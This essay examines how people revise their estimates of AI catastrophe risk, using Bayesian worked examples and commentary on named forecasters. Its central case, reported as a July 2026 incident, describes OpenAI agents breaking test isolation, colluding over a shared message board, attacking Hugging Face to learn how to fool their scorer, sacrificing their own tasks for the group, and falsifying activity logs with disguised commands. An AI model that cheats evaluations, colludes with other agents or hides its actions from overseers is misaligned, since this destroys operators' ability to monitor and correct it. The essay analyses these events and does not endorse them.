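A reader can judge a revision without waiting for a catastrophe if the forecaster says in advance what would change her mind. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and gives a 20% chance that independent evaluators will report a certain dangerous behaviour within a year. She says she would raise her estimate to 10% if they do and lower it to 3.75% if they don't. The weighted average, 20% × 10% + 80% × 3.75%, equals her current 5%, as it should. A year later, anyone can check whether the report appeared and whether she revised her estimate as she said she would. Readers can also combine her 20% forecast with her other one-year forecasts to get a record large enough to score.

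Someone tracking her estimate of AI risk needs to record it as a number, because vague words are easy to reinterpret. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* predicts that a forecaster who said "fair chance" will remember meaning a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. If she expressed her P(doom) only in words, she could reinterpret her earlier opinion in the same way and not notice that it had changed.

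Someone can pass these checks and still be wrong about AI, because her first estimate may have been far off or she may have misjudged what the report would mean. A critic who thinks so can dispute the 10% before the report appears, when neither of them knows which answer will support their view.

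## Checking real changes of mind, case by case

Hardly anyone who publishes a P(doom) says beforehand what would change it. People usually write about a change of mind after it has happened, so readers have to work out what they had expected. The procedure below is meant for people checking their own estimates. An outsider can attempt the first, third and fourth steps, but can seldom complete them.

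1. Fix the question. Write down the outcome, the deadline and any assumption about what people do to prevent it, and make sure that the old and new estimates both answer it.
2. Record conditional forecasts in advance. Choose a few events that will soon either happen or not, and note how likely each one is and what your estimate will be in either case.
3. Split the change into parts, such as the chance that someone builds advanced AI by the deadline and the risk of catastrophe if they do.
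4. Compare each part with what you expected. News that did not surprise you can't justify a change, and news about one part justifies a change in another only if you can say how they are connected.
5. Ask yourself again some weeks later, in a different mood and with a different answer format, because either can change the number when nothing has happened.

### From 6% to 18%

Imagine an expert whose estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 triples in a year.

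| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 | 50% | 90% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 12% | 20% |
| Overall estimate | 6% | 18% |

The 12-point rise divides differently between the two parts depending on which one we change first. If we start with arrival, the estimate goes from 6% to 10.8%, a rise of 4.8 points, and greater danger adds the other 7.2. If we start with danger, it adds 4 points and earlier arrival adds 8. Neither order is more correct, so we can average the two results, which attributes 6.4 points to earlier arrival and 5.6 to greater danger.

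The two changes contribute almost equally to the rise, but they need very different amounts of evidence. Raising the estimate for arrival from 50% to 90% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, while raising the estimate for danger from 12% to 20% requires a ratio of only about 1.8. If the expert explains the whole rise by saying that AI has improved faster than she expected, her explanation supports an increase only to 10.8%.

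Suppose she also recorded two forecasts last year. She thought that an AI model would by now complete a week-long software project with a probability of 60% if advanced AI was going to arrive by 2050, and 15% if it wasn't. She thought a serious escape by AI agents was 80% likely if advanced AI was going to arrive and cause a catastrophe, and 60% likely if it was going to arrive and turn out safe. Both events happened. The software project has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes arrival from 50% to 80%. The escape has a ratio of 1.33, which takes danger from 12% to 15.4%. If neither event bears on the other part, her estimate should now be:

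80% × 15.4% = 12.3%

Her own forecasts therefore support about half of the rise. She may have good reasons for the rest, such as other results she had not thought to forecast. She may decide that her ratios were badly chosen, but then she should say so, since anyone can justify any number by changing the ratios afterwards.

A month later she answers again without looking at her notes. She says 17% when the form asks for a percentage and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, when it asks for odds. Her estimate seems precise to about five points at best, so the difference between 12% and 18% means little. The rise from 6% is probably real, if last year's answer was no more erratic than this year's.

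### A rise that came mostly from a new method

One forum writer published an estimate of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% about a year later, with the working for both. The writer starts from 11 claims, any one of which, if true, would mean no AI doom, such as that AGI is far off or that people would catch and stop a rogue AI. Multiplying the chances that these claims are false gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026.

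The writer then lowers this figure to allow for outside considerations. In 2025 there were three of them: earlier predictions of the end of the world had all failed, superforecasters thought the risk was small, and people with inside knowledge of AI did not seem alarmed. Together they reduced the odds by a factor of about 17. In 2026 the writer dropped the first and third, and combined the remaining figures in a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the median superforecaster's 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

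40% × 42.22% + 60% × 0.88% = 17.42%

The writer says most of the increase came from the change of method. As a check on this claim, the table shows the results of applying each year's method to each year's starting figure.

| Starting figure | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (2025) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.2% (2026) | 4.1% | 17.4% |

If we average over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, the new starting figure accounts for 1.3 of the 14 points and the new method for 12.7. So the writer's account of the change is correct, and a reader who thought the fivefold rise measured the year's news would be badly misled.

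The answer depends heavily on how it is calculated. The writer admits that the 60% weight on superforecasters is largely arbitrary, and used 80% the year before. With 80%, this year's answer would be 9.1%. Keeping 60% but averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities would give about 5%. Either change would affect the result more than everything the writer observed in a year. The mismatch in deadlines matters much less, since using the superforecasters' 2.4% for 2100 would raise the answer only to 18.3%.

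Some of the reasons for changing the method are also evidence. The writer trusts superforecasters less because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold. That is a fair reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but a weak reason to doubt their views of long-run risk, because in the XPT those views were almost unrelated to short-run accuracy. The writer also decided that insiders' silence had never meant much, because officials and developers can miss a danger or see it and carry on. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. If such a statement is evidence of danger, its absence in 2025 was, by the average rule, evidence of safety, though perhaps very weak. The writer was right to remove the discount once insiders had spoken, but goes slightly too far in calling it a mistake from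 the start.

The writer did not revise every claim towards doom. The writer became more hopeful that people would stop a rogue AI in time, and now puts the chance at 30%, because the year's incidents were serious enough to alarm governments but not catastrophic. Someone who was merely frightened would probably not have made that exception. But the writer also concludes that the year disproved the fear of a sudden jump from harmless AI to lethal AI. Minor incidents with today's systems would be just as likely if a jump were still to come, so they are weak evidence against one.

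### Two people who became less worried

A lower estimate needs reasons as much as a higher one does. Another forum writer reported lowering their estimate from roughly 5% to roughly 1% over a couple of years, and described both figures as "vibes". The post took about half an hour to write and lists 11 considerations. The writer labels five as lowering the risk, three as raising it and three as possibly doing either. One reader replied that it was unclear how the list led from 5% to 1%.

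A rough calculation supports the reader's view. A fall from 5% to 1% takes evidence that is 5.2 times as probable in a safe world as in a doomed one. If the eight considerations that affect the estimate were equally strong, the three that raise it would cancel three of the five that lower it, and the remaining two would each need a ratio of about 2.3. That seems high for a reason like "AI revenue is spread over more companies", especially as the writer counts it twice, once for its effect on politics and once for its effect on investment.

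The list also mixes old facts with new ones. The writer says people have always been prone to predict the apocalypse, but that was equally true when the estimate was 5%, so it can explain the fall only if the writer had overlooked it before. The writer also separates considerations that would apply to any civilisation like ours from those that depend on recent choices, and calls the second kind much less important. Yet four of the five considerations that lower the risk depend on recent choices.

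One of those four is easy to check again. The writer had noticed that forecasts of when AGI would arrive seemed to be moving later, which would give governments more time. That is a sensible reason to lower the estimate slightly, but by the same reasoning, the writer should raise it if the forecasts move earlier again. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts suggests that many of them should have moved earlier.

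The second person, a forum writer, gave no number because they doubted that one would mean much. In 2023, after the XPT results came out, the writer moved from deep uncertainty to thinking that AI risk was low in absolute terms, though still unjustifiably high. The main reason was that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than the writer expected. The writer also predicted that there would be warning before a catastrophe, because companies would release faulty systems, cause visible harm and have to withdraw them. The writer's example was the Bing chatbot of early 2023, whose alter ego "Sydney" had unsettled its users.

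The writer's expectation of warnings has held up well. The writer also thought that progress from ever larger models would plausibly slow down, or at least run into severe problems, and was unimpressed by how AI systems did on a test of abstract puzzles. Progress has since been faster than nearly all forecasts. Someone who had relied equally on both reasons should by now have raised the part of their estimate about arrival and kept the part about society's response. Because the writer gave separate reasons, we can tell which part should change even without a number.

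### Hinton's switch and his later figures

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton "suddenly switched" his view on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. A change of mind about whether such AI will arrive can raise a person's overall estimate of AI risk without any new belief about how the AI would behave, as in the invented expert's step from 6% to 10.8%.

His later statements are hard to compare over time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to extinction risk, quotes two of his estimates. His personal figure in 2024 was more than 50%. He also said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. These figures do not show that he changed his mind, because only the lower one has a deadline and an audience that expects a cautious answer.

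His public estimate has since stayed at 10 to 20%, while the period in which he thinks disaster might come has shrunk to perhaps ten years. Suppose he had always meant 10% over twenty years, and his estimate of the chance of superhuman AI in that period had risen from 50% to 90%. The implied chance of disaster if such AI arrived would then have fallen from 20% to 11%. Either he has become much more hopeful that people can control such AI, or his public estimate does not follow his beliefs closely. His remark to the Guardian that he was not predicting anything favours the second explanation. Whether the estimate next changes or stays the same would therefore be weak evidence about his beliefs.

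### Gowers and the book he avoided

Gowers admits that he did not look at the arguments sooner because, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he would have to do something about it. He compares this with Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which he never read because people told him it would make him a vegetarian. He later cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about animals too.

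That sequence suggests how such a motive works. His concern for animals grew after he had given up most meat, when caring about them required little further sacrifice. Something similar may have happened with AI. By the time he read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he had joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute, so he had already accepted some of the responsibility he had feared. Losing his reluctance may well have improved his estimate, but it doesn't show how high the estimate should be.

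Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that his own objections came from the first layer. That is a good reason to revise an estimate, because he had given those objections more weight than they deserved. But anyone who follows him risks being swayed by whichever side they read last, which depends on the layer where they stop. Reading one strong book usually takes a person to the end of an even-numbered layer, where the last arguments are from the worried side.

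Gowers found the book better than he had expected, and his expectations had come partly from reviews. As with the audience at Harvard, only the difference between what he expected and what he found should have changed his estimate of AI risk.

Unlike most people, he also has a record of what he used to think. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation, still unreleased, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book. His main argument then was that AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants. Events can test part of that argument. The danger depends less on whether an AI system feels a desire than on whether it keeps pursuing an aim that its operators have forbidden, as a great many systems did in the summer of 2026.

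### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found ways to communicate during a test, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers were looking for information about how the test was scored so that they could cheat without being caught.

Ajeya Cotra was one of the independent investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she had been wrong about when she began:

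- She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, not that hundreds had worked together.
- She had taken reports of agents leaving notes for each other as garbled, but one message board alone held over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.
- She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. They already had a way to get those, and wanted to fool the scorer.
- Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others learn something.
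- Agents tried to falsify the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands disguised as other commands.

This is the clearest published case of a revision based on evidence, because Cotra says what she expected and what she found. But she formed these expectations after the first news of the attack, so they show how much worse the details were than the early reports, not how improbable she would have thought the whole event in January. The five surprises are also not independent of one another, since large-scale cooperation is less surprising once hundreds of agents share a message board. If each surprise had an independent likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a credence from 10% to 46%. If the first had a ratio of 1.5 and each of the others contributed only 1.1, the result would be about 20%.

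Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. That describes how far AI behaviour has come. It doesn't imply a 50% chance that a takeover will happen, just as a climber halfway up a mountain may still be very unlikely to reach the top.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also treated the incident as new evidence. In *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He attributed the change to the agents' communication and their willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group. He argued that people find both difficult, and that AI systems may be better at them and much faster. This reason is relevant to his conclusion because it concerns who would win a conflict. However, Clark does not give an earlier forecast for comparison.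 He also quotes Cotra at length, so a reader who has already raised her estimate because of Cotra's findings should not raise it again because they alarmed Clark.

### A risk that one writer already knew about

The forum essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a different kind of change. The writer works for an AI safety organisation and had known the arguments for years, but had held a P(doom) of 5 to 15% "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The writer says the vividness of the incident removed a belief that had served as "a protective emotional buffer".

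On that description, the incident would be a reason to re-examine the estimate but hardly to raise it. The essay, though, contains more evidence than the writer acknowledges. While helping to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer had found it ridiculous that an AI system would decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. Then something very close to that happened. If "ridiculous" meant a 5% chance, the event could justify multiplying the writer's estimate by up to 20, though the real figure should be far lower, since an escape does not make a catastrophe certain. The writer also reports coming to believe, for other reasons, that AI companies are more reckless than they had seemed and that governments may have much less time to react.

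So the feeling and the evidence arrived together, and the writer can't separate them. The writer admits finding it hard not to twist facts to fit a gut feeling. Checking the wording helps a little. The writer now calls serious loss of control "the default path", but only if society does not respond, and thinks society will more likely than not be steered off that path. The old estimate of 5 to 15% had no such condition. The new view puts the overall chance of losing control below 50%, and the writer still expects the city below the plane window to be there in fifty years. The writer's alarm has grown more than the estimate implied by the essay's wording has.

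### What Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. A month earlier, Bensinger and colleagues, including both men, had written that such AI was very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones.

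A year later, *One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary essay on the book, presented the summer's events as part of a single development. Agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, were active on the internet in June and attacked other companies in July. In October, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares gave better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left.

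These odds don't measure the incident's importance. Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, so his pessimism long predates the agents involved. Someone who already thinks a disaster is more likely than not can at most double their estimate, and should barely change it if they expected agents to behave like this. The incident can still increase support for Soares's theory among people who doubted it, to the extent that it was more likely under his theory than under rival ones.

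Suppose a reader is undecided between three views, and judges how likely each made an incident like this one by the end of 2026.

| View | Credence before | Chance of such an incident | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents form goals people can't control, and stronger ones will be catastrophic | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Agents trained to score well will cheat, but developers can correct this | 30% | 80% | 55% |
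| Agents mostly do as people tell them | 60% | 20% | 27% |

The incident nearly doubles her credence in the pessimistic view, but it does the same for the view that cheating is a correctable fault. If she had not thought of that middle view and had given its 30% to the third view, her credence in the pessimistic view would have risen to 31%. Much of the disagreement over what the incident means therefore comes from people considering different alternatives.

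The two views in the table that predicted the incident differ on some of its details. An agent that cares only about its own score should want to fool the scorer, as most of the attackers tried to do, but it should not want to fail its own task to benefit others. The sacrifices are therefore harder for the middle view to explain, and Clark was right to single them out. They don't settle the matter, because agents trained on human writing might imitate teamwork without sharing any lasting goal.

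A fair assessor also asks both sides what evidence would have counted against their view. The MIRI writers' predictions concern AI more capable than any human, which the July agents were not. If the pessimists would have stayed just as confident after a summer of obedient agents, because the dangerous systems had yet to come, then the agents' disobedience should not make them more confident. Sceptics who say that the incident shows only how poorly OpenAI had secured its tests would likewise need to name some behaviour by agents in a test that they would accept as a warning.

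Some interpretations of the incident even support opposite changes in the estimate. The writer whose estimate was 17.42% became slightly more hopeful about society's response because of the year's incidents, and the 2023 writer had treated early warnings as a reason for calm. An incident can increase the danger if advanced AI arrives and also make governments more likely to act. Whether a person's overall estimate should rise depends on which effect is larger, so two people who agree on every fact could reasonably end up further apart in their estimates.

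How the public learned of the incident also affects how strongly quiet months suggest safety. The journalist Casey Newton points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) that no US rule required OpenAI to disclose so much, and that it let outside researchers in voluntarily. Suppose that a year with a serious incident is 90% likely in a dangerous world and 50% likely in a safe one. If companies disclosed every incident, a year with no reported incident would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which is strong evidence of safety. If only three incidents in ten become public, the ratio is 0.86, which is very weak evidence. A reported incident has a ratio of 1.8 in both cases. Someone who thought before July that companies would have to reveal such events, and now doubts it, should be somewhat less reassured by earlier quiet years.

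### What outsiders can't see

All these judgements rest on what people say about their own reasons, and people can be sincerely wrong about those. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all of them denied that its position might have mattered when the researchers asked. Gowers, the writer at 17.42% and the swarm essayist all volunteer unflattering causes, such as avoidance, a faulty method or a need for comfort. Their accounts are therefore more believable than ones that mention only evidence, but they may still be incomplete.

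Published cases are also a skewed sample. Suppose that among 1,000 people who follow AI closely, 100 become much more worried in a year, 100 become much less worried and 800 hardly change. If one in five of the first group writes about it, one in twenty of the second and one in 200 of the third, readers will find 20 essays by people who became more worried, five by people who became less worried and four by people who hardly changed. They could easily conclude that the field as a whole is becoming more worried. People who write at length about their reasons may also be more careful than those who don't, so these essays probably make the average change of mind look better reasoned than it is.

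The most serious gap is in the second step of the procedure, because none of the accounts discussed here includes a full set of conditional forecasts from before the change. An outsider can only piece together substitutes, such as an unreleased recording, a joke about a ridiculous scenario or ten years without pension contributions. These can show that someone was surprised, but not how surprised. The writer whose estimate is 17.42% published every input, so if the estimate changes again in 2027, readers will be able to see whether the writer changed a claim about AI or the weight given to the superforecasters.
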